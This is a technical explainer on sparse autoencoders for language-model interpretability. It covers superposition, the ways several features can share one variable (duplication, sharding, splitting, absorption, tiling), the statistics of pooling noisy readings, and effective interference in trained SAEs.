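# Redundant and distributed representations in sparse autoencoder features

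## Sparse autoencoders and the ways several features can share one variable

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part, called an SAE feature, should ideally represent one recognisable concept, such as a language, a grammatical role or the topic of coffee. In practice, several features often represent the same concept. They may duplicate one another, each cover some of the cases where the concept occurs, or represent it only in combination. A detector that uses just one of these features will therefore miss some inputs, and counting features will overstate the number of concepts. For most such groups, it is also unclear whether the network itself stores the concept several times or the SAE split a single concept into pieces.

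### Activations, directions and superposition

For every token of text (a word or piece of a word), each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, its activations. The list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. Much research on SAEs starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a quantity by moving the activation vector along a fixed direction, further for larger values. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes two such quantities as $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, multiplying each value by its own direction and adding the results. The paper calls the quantities "features", but SAE research also uses that word for the units that an SAE learns. Here, an underlying variable is a quantity that the network represents, and an SAE feature is a learned unit, which may or may not match an underlying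 variable.

A layer with 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 variables if their directions must all be at right angles. In superposition, a layer stores more variables than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This causes interference, because a reading of one variable also picks up a trace of every other active variable whose direction overlaps with it.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect completely. Their model compresses a vector $x$ of made-up variables into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then rebuilds it as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five variables and two dimensions, the model kept the two most important variables and dropped the other three when the variables were active most of the time. When the variables were sparse (zero on most inputs),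 the model also represented additional ones, using directions that were not all perpendicular. This works because sparse variables are seldom active at the same time and the ReLU filters out small amounts of interference. A purely linear model never represented the additional variables. The demonstration is conclusive for the toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of the geometry carries over to real ones.

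### How an SAE takes activations apart

If only a few of the variables in superposition are active on any input, one can try to recover them by finding a large set of directions such that a few of them add up to each activation vector. Mathematicians and neuroscientists had long studied this problem as dictionary learning or sparse coding, and an SAE is an approximate method for it that takes little compute. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) preferred SAEs to stronger algorithms partly because they are faster and partly because a stronger algorithm might extract variables that the network itself cannot read.

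An SAE has two halves. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes how strongly each feature $i$ fires, and the decoder adds up the directions of the features that fired:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The encoder weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$ determine when feature $i$ fires. When it fires, the feature adds a multiple of its decoder direction $d_i$ to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, which also includes a constant offset $b_d$. The vectors $w_i$ and $d_i$ can point in different directions, and several kinds of sharing depend on this. The full set of $m$ features, called the dictionary, is normally far larger than the number of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse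 autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ while keeping few features active. There are three common ways to enforce this sparsity.

The L1 method adds a penalty on total activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. Because the penalty depends on the size of the activations as well as how many are nonzero, it pulls all of them towards zero. An SAE could also lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to match. To prevent this, training usually holds every $d_i$ at length one.

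An L0 penalty, $\lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$, counts the active features regardless of their size. Because this count changes only in jumps, it provides no useful gradient for ordinary training. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) worked around this by estimating the gradient of the expected loss. They also replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, $\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta)$, where $H$ is the Heaviside step function. JumpReLU leaves values above the threshold $\theta$ unchanged and sets values below it to zero.

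A TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the method for image classification, and Gao and colleagues applied it to language models.

All three limit activity on each input. None of them limits how many features, across the whole dictionary, serve the same variable.

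### One variable, one feature, and the departures from it

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe the ideal as a one-to-one correspondence in which each feature represents one concept and each concept has one feature. Researchers have worked mostly on the first condition, and Zhang and Wang note that few evaluations measure the second. They also point out that dictionary size alone can break the second condition. If a dictionary has more features than the layer has concepts, the surplus features must either never fire or share a concept with another feature.

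The simplest way for two features to share one variable is exact duplication, in which they have the same encoder and the same decoder direction and so fire on the same inputs. One feature could replace both. An L0 penalty or a TopK limit discourages such pairs, because merging them frees a slot for another active feature.

Sharding also involves nearly identical decoder directions, but the encoders differ and the features fire in largely separate contexts. Zhang and Wang, who coined the term, give the example of colour. An SAE may learn several features of the form "colour and some context", where the context might be gendered language or a position in the sentence, instead of one feature that fires whenever colour is relevant. Exactly one of these features fires whenever colour matters, and an analyst who traces the network's behaviour to that feature will attribute the behaviour to both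 the colour and the context.

In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary appears as several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, "mathematics" might split into "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an SAE trained on the model Gemma-2-2B in which one feature fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with an uppercase "L". They consider such splits mostly harmless because both features are easy to recognise.

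They are much more worried about absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on cases that a more specific feature has taken over. In their main example, a feature fires on almost every token starting with S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction contains a portion of the "starts with S" direction. Unlike shards, which are peers that cover different cases, the general feature in absorption appears to cover every case but has gaps that are hard to notice from the examples on which it fires.

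Tiling occurs with variables that take a range of values, such as temperature or age. Each feature covers one part of the range, and together the features encode the variable's position in it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from neuroscience, where each neuron in a population responds to its own part of a quantity's range. The paper uses "manifold" to mean a curved, low-dimensional shape on which the activations for such a variable lie.

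Last comes joint representation, in which no single feature suffices even on one input. Bhalla and colleagues give a precise version for manifolds. A small fixed group $S$ of features captures the manifold if

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for every point $x$ on it, with $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance. In the ideal case the same few features fire for every value, and only the proportions between their activations reveal which value it is. A different version concerns categories. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and prove that one ReLU feature can pick out that set exactly only if a single flat boundary divides it from everything else. Where other inputs surround the concept on several sides, a group can still succeed if each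 feature excludes one side and membership requires all of them to fire. Even a group fails, however, once outside inputs fall within the convex hull of the concept, the smallest region without dents that contains it.

Several of these labels can apply at once because they describe different things. Splitting describes a difference between two dictionaries, sharding and absorption describe decoders and firing patterns within one dictionary, and tiling and joint representation describe how a value is encoded. Bhalla and colleagues found trained SAEs mostly in a mixed state they call dilution, where more features fire than are needed to represent the manifold, and some respond to a narrow part of it while others respond broadly.

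### A worked example: four features about coffee

Suppose a network represents the variable "about coffee" with the value 1 on each of six inputs, and four SAE features carry it. The numbers below are invented.

| Input | A: drinks | B: brewing | C: trade | D: caffeine | Sum | Sum without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a flat white to go" | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| "grind it just before brewing" | 0 | 1.02 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
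| "arabica futures fell again" | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "two cups and I can't sleep" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| "our barista pours it by hand" | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| "decaf now outsells instant" | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Each feature is inactive on four of the six inputs, so any one of them alone would miss two thirds of the cases as a coffee detector. The group's summed activity stays between 0.97 and 1.03.

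Compare a second group, in which four features each fire at 0.25 on all six inputs. Its sum is 1 throughout, so by that measure the groups are almost the same. If all the features in both groups write the same direction $d$, their contribution to the reconstruction is $(\sum_i f_i)\,d$ in either case, and the reconstruction error cannot tell them apart. (Where the decoder directions differ somewhat, the corresponding quantity is a weighted sum, with each activation multiplied by $d_i \cdot d$.)

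Deleting one feature affects the two groups differently. In the second group, the sum falls from 1 to 0.75 everywhere, and any remaining feature, multiplied by four, still gives the variable exactly. These features are redundant, meaning that they carry overlapping information and one can be removed with little loss of information. In the coffee group, deleting A reduces the sum to zero on the first input and halves it on the fifth. This variable is distributed, meaning that several features must be read together to recover it, and there is hardly any redundancy beyond the partial overlap on the last two inputs. A representation can also be both redundant and distributed. If many features cover broad, overlapping ranges of temperature, an analyst could lose any one of them and still read the temperature from several of the others.

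Over the six inputs, the total L1 penalty is nearly the same for both groups, at $5.98\lambda$ for the coffee group and $6\lambda$ for the duplicates. The total L0 penalty is $8\lambda$ for the coffee group and $24\lambda$ for the duplicates. It would be $6\lambda$ for a single feature that covered all six inputs, or for four features that covered them without overlapping.

*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the SAE features behind a chat assistant's personas, already allows for this pattern in its method. If $C$ features share a variable, each should fire on only about $1/C$ of the relevant inputs. For one set of tokens, the study uses $C = 2.5$ and keeps any feature that fires on at least 40% of the samples, rather than requiring nearly all of them. It bases this value on earlier measurements, which found an average of about 1.5 to 3 features per split variable. The rule assumes that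 the features fire equally often and never on the same input. In the coffee table, overlap raises each feature's share from a quarter to a third.

### From distributed codes to clusters of features

The idea that many units might together carry one piece of information is much older than SAEs. Bau (2024) recounts in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued in the 1980s against the view that single neurons stand for single concepts. They held that each neuron helps encode many concepts and that the population as a whole carries the information. They also saw that if one set of neurons encodes a point's horizontal position and another set encodes its vertical position, showing two points at once makes it ambiguous which horizontal position goes with which vertical one.

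"Distributed" has been used in more than one sense. Elhage and colleagues give the example of sixteen items, made from four shapes in four colours. A local code gives each item its own neuron, so it needs sixteen. Another code uses four neurons for shape and four for colour, and a third labels the items in binary with only four neurons. People have called both of these last two codes distributed, though the first represents independent properties separately and the second represents more items than it has neurons. Both have little or no redundancy. In the binary code, losing one neuron makes each item indistinguishable from one other.

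*Toy Models of Superposition* described the second meaning in terms of directions and interference, and named sparse coding as a natural way to reverse it. SAEs were an attempt to turn a distributed code back into a local one. The first large demonstration, *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported that this worked for many features and also that the features "appear in clusters". Bricken and colleagues compared the features for base64, a scheme that writes computer data as letters and digits, across dictionaries of different sizes. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Together, the three features covered about the same text as the single feature in the smallest dictionary. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text.

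### Redundancy in the network or in the dictionary

Such clusters have two possible explanations. The network may represent several closely related variables along slightly different directions, which the SAE then recovers, or it may have a single direction that the SAE has divided. Bricken and colleagues conjectured the former, supposing that "true features" often come in tight bundles of similar directions and that a larger dictionary resolves more of each bundle. The base64 case gives this some support, because the split follows a distinction that matters to the network's predictions. The feature that fires on digits gives much less weight to a digit as the next token, which is correct because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks consist of features at all or features are a convenient description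 after the fact.

Absorption, by contrast, suggests that the SAE is the source, not the network. Nothing about the word "short" requires the network to store "starts with S" differently for that word. According to Chanin and colleagues, the SAE folds the "starts with S" direction into the feature for "short" so that one fewer feature has to be active, and it would do so even if the network kept the two perfectly distinct.

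Tiling fits neither explanation neatly. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. They argue that such a variable is irreducible: no rotation or shift of the axes turns it into two independent variables, or into two that never occur together. A circle needs two coordinates, so no single SAE feature can represent it, and the network's geometry makes some group of features unavoidable. But the geometry does not determine which group. Bhalla and colleagues note that many different tilings can represent the same curve equally well, so two training runs may place the boundaries between tiles differently without either being wrong. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models training as an allocation problem,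 in which the SAE divides a limited number of features among the variables and the loss on each variable depends on how many it receives. In that model, which leaves out absorption for simplicity, the size of a group depends on the total number of features available as well as on the variable.

The opposite error is also possible, because a network can be redundant without any group of features appearing. Suppose it writes the coffee variable $c$ along two separate directions, $u_1$ and $u_2$, always in equal amounts. The activations then contain $c\,u_1 + c\,u_2 = c\,(u_1 + u_2)$, which is the same as one variable written along the direction $u_1 + u_2$, so one SAE feature reconstructs it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general limit that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two true features that always occur together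 in the data. An SAE can therefore reveal redundancy in the network only if the copies differ on some inputs. If they never do, the evidence has to come from outside the reconstruction, for instance from later layers that read one copy and not the other.

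## What adding up a group does to noise, interference and robustness

When no single SAE feature covers a variable, adding up the activations of the whole group can cover more of it. Engineers and neuroscientists have long added up signals because independent errors partly cancel. A sum of SAE features can benefit in both ways, but its errors cancel much less than we would expect from the comparison with neurons.

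### Averaging several noisy readings

Suppose $n$ detectors all report the same value $v$, each with its own error, so that $y_i = v + e_i$. Every error has mean zero and variance $s^2$, and any two errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the average reading is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2}{n^2} = \frac{s^2\,\big(1 + (n-1)r\big)}{n}$$

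Averaging ten readings with independent errors ($r = 0$) reduces the variance to $0.10\,s^2$. With $r = 0.2$, ten readings reduce it only to $0.28\,s^2$, about the same as 3.6 independent readings would. More readings hardly help, because the variance equals $r s^2 + (1-r)s^2/n$ and the first term does not depend on $n$. A hundred readings give $0.208\,s^2$, and no number of them brings the variance below $0.2\,s^2$, the value for five independent readings.

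Neuroscientists met this limit when they asked why perception is not much more sensitive than a single neuron. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, noted that one neuron often signals a small change in a stimulus about as well as a trained observer detects it, although the observer has many neurons to draw on. They recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously during repeats of the same stimulus and found that their spike counts had an average correlation of 0.12. By the formula above, even this weak correlation limits an infinite pool to the equivalent of about eight independent neurons. Their own theoretical analysis also found that weak correlation can substantially limit what a pool can signal. *A computational relationship between thalamic sensory neural responses and contrast perception* gives 0.1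 to 0.2 as the typical range for nearby neurons in sensory cortex, so the example with $r = 0.2$ is at the upper end.

The same formula appears in *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception* as a signal-to-noise ratio. The summed response of $M$ neurons with mean response $\langle X \rangle$ has a signal of $M\langle X\rangle$ and noise of $\sqrt{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)r\sigma^2}$. The ratio is the same whether an analyst adds up the group or averages it, because averaging divides both signal and noise by $M$.

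The floor applies to a plain average of equally responsive detectors, and other ways of combining them can do better. If one detector reports $v + e$ and another reports $0.5v + e$, with exactly the same error, subtracting the second from the first leaves $0.5v$ with no error. Errors that oppose each other also help, because when $r$ is negative the variance of the average is below $s^2/n$, reaching zero at $r = -1/(n-1)$. Something close to this happens when an SAE divides one quantity between two features. If the first feature's share is slightly too large, the second's is correspondingly smaller, and the total stays right.

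### Losing one member, or disturbing all of them

Suppose $n$ features contribute equally to a sum. Deleting one removes $1/n$ of the sum, or 10% for a group of ten. An analyst who knows which feature is missing can average the other nine instead, which raises the variance only from $0.28\,s^2$ to $0.289\,s^2$ when $r = 0.2$. An error of size $c$ in one feature moves the average by $c/n$.

A disturbance that shifts every member of a group by $c$ also shifts the average by $c$, however large the group. Adding members therefore only reduces the effect of disturbances that affect members independently. For SAE features, a shared disturbance could be any change to the activation vector along a direction that all the group's encoders respond to.

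The $1/n$ rule also assumes that the shares are equal on every input, which isn't true of a group whose members cover different contexts. Feature A supplies 24% of the coffee group's total activity, close to the 25% the rule predicts, even though one input depends on it entirely. The average loss can therefore look mild while some inputs lose the variable completely, which matters when designing experiments that ablate whole groups.

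### Leakage from an unrelated variable

Superposition adds a second source of error. Suppose an unrelated variable is active with value 1 along a direction $u$, and each feature in a group reads the activations along a direction $w_i$ that overlaps slightly with $u$. The average then picks up a leak of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot u$$

If a group has 16 members, each with an overlap of size 0.05, and all the overlaps have the same sign, the average leak is 0.05, the same as for one feature alone. If the signs are random and independent, positive and negative leaks mostly cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) leak is $0.05/\sqrt{16} = 0.0125$. Summing instead of averaging multiplies both figures by 16, to 0.8 and 0.2, but it also multiplies the signal by 16.

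The members' leaks can have random signs only if their encoders point in clearly different directions. Features whose encoders are nearly parallel must have nearly the same overlap with $u$, so their leaks are nearly equal and averaging does not reduce them. In groups that divide a variable by context, only one or two members are active on a given input, so the sum contains one leak at full size and no others to cancel it. The encoder's threshold helps in these groups by keeping a small leak from switching on the inactive members.

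### Every feature reads the same activation vector

Neurons in a pool owe part of their variability to their own inputs and chemistry, so their errors can be largely independent. SAE features have no such separate sources of noise. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, write every feature's activation as a function of the same activation vector. Because the encoder is deterministic, any random noise in the features was already in that vector, and adding the features up therefore cannot average it away. This is inferred from the definition rather than measured, but a short calculation makes it precise.

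Let the activation vector be $x = v u + \varepsilon$, where $u$ is the variable's unit direction and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$ along every direction. Suppose $n$ active features have encoder directions $w_i$ of length one, each with $w_i \cdot u = a$. Each feature then reads $av$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise in two readings has a correlation equal to the cosine between their encoder directions. That cosine takes the place of $r$ in the pooling formula. But the average of the readings is

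$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot x = \bar w \cdot x$$

which is one reading of $x$ along the average direction $\bar w$. Its squared signal-to-noise ratio, for $v = 1$, is $a^2 / (\sigma^2 \lVert \bar w \rVert^2)$. Because $a = \bar w \cdot u$ cannot exceed $\lVert \bar w \rVert$, this ratio cannot exceed $1/\sigma^2$, and a single reading along $u$ already achieves $1/\sigma^2$.

For example, take ten features whose encoders have pairwise cosines of 0.2, with $a = 0.5$. One feature alone has a ratio of $0.25/\sigma^2$. Averaging all ten raises it to $0.25/(0.28\,\sigma^2)$, or about $0.89/\sigma^2$, which is much higher but still below the ratio from reading $x$ directly. Averaging compensates for the encoders' poor alignment with $v$, but it does not remove any noise that a well-aligned reading would keep. Thresholds make the algebra harder, but the conclusion still holds because the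 features are functions of $x$, and no function of $x$ can contain more information about $v$ than $x$ does.

Summing a group of features can restore signal that the SAE itself divided among them. If an analyst uses feature A from the coffee table to estimate the variable, the mean squared error over the six inputs is 0.72, almost all of it from inputs on which A is inactive. The group's sum has an error of 0.0006. None of that improvement comes from cancelling random noise, because the variable was present at full strength in $x$ on every input and the encoders distributed it among four features. A group's outperforming its best member therefore does not show that the network holds several independent copies of the variable. To test that, an experimenter would have to compare the group with a good estimate taken directly from $x$.

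### The energy of a sum

The decoder also adds features up, as vectors, and the result depends on the angles between them. Leaving out the constant offset, the reconstruction is $\hat x = \sum_i f_i d_i$. Its average squared length, which researchers call its energy, expands into one term per feature and one term per pair:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\lVert \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[f_i^2] + 2\sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]$$

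Here all decoder directions have length one, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over inputs. If four features fire together with activation 1 and their decoder directions are at right angles, the sum of their contributions has a squared length of 4. If every pair has a decoder cosine of 0.5 instead, the six pairs add $2 \times 6 \times 0.5 = 6$, for a total of 10. If the directions are identical, the total is 16. If every pair has a cosine of $-1/3$, as when the directions point from the center of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, the contributions cancel and the total is zero.

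The pair term for two features is nonzero only if their decoder directions overlap and they fire on the same input, and neither condition implies the other. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features in an SAE with perfect reconstruction can have identical decoder directions and never fire on the same input, or have perpendicular directions and perfectly matching activations. In both cases the pair term adds nothing to the energy.

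Comparing the individual and pair terms also distinguishes features that take turns firing from duplicates that fire together, which the reconstruction error cannot do. If four features with the same decoder direction each fire at 1 on a different quarter of the inputs, the individual terms add up to 1 and the pair terms are zero. If all four fire at 0.25 on every input, the individual terms add up to 0.25 and the pair terms to 0.75.

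### Effective interference

Most measures of interference look only at decoder cosines, and so treat a pair of features that never fire together in the same way as a pair that always do. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose the pair term from the energy identity as a better measure. They call it effective interference and split it into three factors:

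$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j] = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

The overlap $\rho_{ij}$ is the decoder cosine, $\pi_{ij}$ is the fraction of inputs on which both features fire, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations on those inputs. Pairs with different values of these factors can have the same $I_{ij}$. For example, with an overlap of 0.5, $I_{ij} = 0.01$ both for a pair that fires together on one input in ten with an average product of 0.2 and for a pair that fires together on one input in a thousand with an average product of 20. The three factors distinguish these cases, which matters to an analyst who worries about rare inputs with very large errors.

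Because activations are never negative, $I_{ij}$ has the same sign as the cosine. Costa and Tolooshams call a positive value constructive, because the pair adds more energy than the two features would separately, and a negative value destructive. They warn against reading approval or disapproval into these words. The reconstruction error is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat x - x \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat x \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[x \cdot \hat x] + \mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2$$

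and effective interference appears only in the first term. Two features with a cosine of 0.5 and activations of 1 illustrate the problem. They produce $\hat x = d_1 + d_2$, with a squared length of 3. If the true activation vector is $d_1 + d_2$, the reconstruction is perfect. If it is half that, the reconstruction overshoots and the squared error is 0.75. The effective interference is 0.5 in both cases, so its sign alone cannot say whether the reconstruction improves, and it says still less about whether the features are interpretable or affect the network's behaviour.

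A high effective interference value also does not show that features share a variable. Two features for different topics that often occur in the same text can have substantial effective interference, while the four coffee features that activate one at a time would have none. Costa and Tolooshams accept this limitation. They state that the measure changes when a feature splits or is absorbed, but that detecting either requires other evidence. Toy networks can also learn constructive overlap between variables that tend to occur together, so a positive value in an SAE may reflect the network the SAE was trained on.

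### Four ways an encoder copes with overlap

Overlapping decoder directions make it harder for the encoder to work out how much of each feature is present. Suppose $x = d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4$, where the directions are unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5. Every activation should be 1, but an encoder that takes the dot product of $x$ with each decoder direction gets $1 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ for each feature. The extra 1.5 is cross-talk from the other three features.

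Costa and Tolooshams derive what has to offset that excess. With $\delta = x - \hat x$ for the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and $x$ measured from the constant offset, every active feature satisfies

$$0 = (w_i \cdot d_i - 1)\,f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot d_j)\,f_j + b_i + w_i \cdot \delta$$

Four terms must add up to zero: the error in measuring the feature's own contribution, the cross-talk, the bias, and the feature's response to the part of the input left unreconstructed. Cross-talk can therefore persist only if another term offsets it. Costa and Tolooshams start with the most restricted encoder and loosen one constraint at a time, which gives four ways for this to happen.

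The most restricted encoder uses the decoder directions themselves (researchers call such weights "tied"), at unit length and with no bias. If the activations are also the best possible ones for the features that are active, the remainder has no effect and the cross-talk has to vanish by itself. Provided the activations vary enough across inputs, that requires the active features to be at right angles. Costa and Tolooshams show for two active features that a small step of training, with step size $\eta$, changes $2\rho_{ij}^2$ by approximately

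$$-8\eta\,\rho_{ij}^2\,\lVert f_i d_i - f_j d_j \rVert^2$$

so the pair moves towards perpendicular. This push exists only on inputs where both features fire. Features that never fire together can keep any overlap, and training has no reason to make the dictionary as a whole perpendicular. The formula also implies that two exact duplicates feel no push, because their contributions are equal and the last factor is zero. Near-duplicates feel only a weak one.

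An encoder with a bias can subtract the average cross-talk. In the example, a bias of $-1.5$ reduces the reading of 2.5 to the correct value of 1. But the bias is the same on every input, so if only the first feature is present ($x = d_1$), the encoder computes $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and the ReLU outputs 0.

Alternatively, the encoder can keep the decoder's direction and change the length of its weights, which Costa and Tolooshams call its gain. A gain of 0.4 also turns 2.5 into 1, but it gives a reading of 0.4 instead of 1 when the first feature is present alone. The gain is below one when average cross-talk is positive and above one when it is negative.

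An untied encoder has the most freedom because its weights need not match the decoder directions. Its weight vector $w_1$ can satisfy $w_1 \cdot d_1 = 1$ while being perpendicular to $d_2$, $d_3$ and $d_4$. The reading is then correct whether the first feature appears alone or with the others, even though the decoder directions overlap. A large dictionary can do this only approximately, because each set of active features requires different encoder weights, but each feature has only one weight vector for all inputs.

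In this last case, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ along every direction of $x$, each of the four untied readings has a noise variance of $1.6\,\sigma^2$, because avoiding the other directions requires longer weight vectors. The errors have a correlation of $-0.25$, so by the pooling formula the average of the four has a variance of $1.6\,\sigma^2 \times 0.25 / 4 = 0.1\,\sigma^2$. If all four activations are equal, a single reading along $d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4$ has the same precision, so averaging removes the extra noise introduced by separating the features.

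### How much interaction trained SAEs contain

To test the theory, Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with about 40 active per token, and was trained on 200 million tokens. They tested the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs described earlier, along with two other types. BatchTopK SAEs apply the TopK limit across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. Matryoshka SAEs train nested portions of the dictionary so that each can reconstruct the activations on its own. For each of the four types, they compared five encoders, from fully restricted to untied.

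In the restricted SAEs, overlap across the whole dictionary rose during training, while effective interference fell from an early peak. Training therefore reduced overlap between features that fired together and let other overlaps grow, as the theory predicts. Pairs of features that often fired strongly together had cosines clustered near zero. In SAEs with a bias, an adjustable gain or an untied encoder, some of these pairs kept a clearly positive cosine. In the untied SAEs, however, each feature's encoder response to the other feature in such a pair stayed close to zero, so the features overlapped in the decoder without much disturbing each other's readings.

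The formulas for the bias and the gain also predicted the learned values well. The learned bias differed from the prediction by 0.04 to 0.05 on average in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and by 0.11 to 0.14 in Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs. The learned gain differed by 0.03 to 0.06 and 0.11 to 0.15, respectively. These differences arise because the theory assumes the best possible activations for each set of active features, and trained encoders only approach them.

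In the untied SAEs, constructive and destructive interaction terms added up to about 40–50% of the reconstruction's energy when their signs were ignored, and to a net 15–25% after cancellation. At the midpoints of these ranges, constructive terms would make up about a third of the energy and destructive terms about an eighth. In the restricted SAEs, particularly JumpReLU, sizeable positive and negative terms almost cancelled, so the net figure alone would have hidden most of the interaction.

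The reconstruction error fell at the same time. The table gives the fraction of variance that each SAE left unexplained on two million held-out tokens.

| Encoder | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, unit length, no bias | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.100 |
| Tied, with bias | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.091 | 0.086 |
| Tied, with gain | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Tied, with gain and bias | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
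| Untied, no bias | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.083 |

The untied encoder lowers the error by 17% to 32% compared with the most restricted one, and adding a bias alone achieves most of that reduction. These results do not show that constructive interference improves reconstruction, because removing the encoder's restrictions changes both and the experiment does not vary one while holding the other fixed. The untied dictionaries also had more features that never fired, up to 17.6% for JumpReLU, so the dictionaries being compared had different numbers of working features.

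This interaction is spread unevenly across pairs, which an average over all pairs does not show. If 40 of 16,384 features fired at random on each token, a given pair would fire together on about six tokens in a million. Costa and Tolooshams found that average co-activation in TopK SAEs closely followed this estimate as they varied the dictionary size and the number of active features. A larger dictionary spread co-activation over more pairs. With more active features, pairs fired together more often but with smaller activations, and net interference showed no consistent trend.

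Publicly available SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, trained by other researchers with different procedures, generally showed even higher effective interference than the untied SAEs in the experiment. The increase from restricted to free encoders also appeared in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. The pattern is therefore not limited to one training run, although most of the controlled comparisons used a single random seed. The sizes of the separate contributions in a group of features do not add up to the size of their combined contribution, and in SAEs of this kind the difference can be considerable.

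### Averaging over neurons inside the network

An SAE cannot gain independent readings by adding features to its dictionary, but a network can build redundancy into its own neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use a logical task to show how in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. A layer receives $m$ binary inputs, only a few of which are 1 at a time, and has to make the AND of every pair available to the next layer. The direct method uses one neuron per pair to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs.

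Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 and a bias of $-1$, so that it fires when at least two inputs in its subset are on. The next layer reads the AND of a pair of inputs by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Each of these neurons is unreliable alone because it also responds to other pairs. But their other inputs differ, so when one neuron gives a false positive, the rest usually don't.

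Suppose 20 neurons are connected to both inputs of a pair, and one of the 20 is also connected to a third input. If the third input and only one of the pair are on, that neuron outputs 1 and the other 19 output 0, so the average is 0.05 instead of the correct 0. If all three inputs are on, the average is 1.05 instead of the correct 1. Losing one of the 20 neurons would reduce the signal by about a twentieth, as with any group of equal members.

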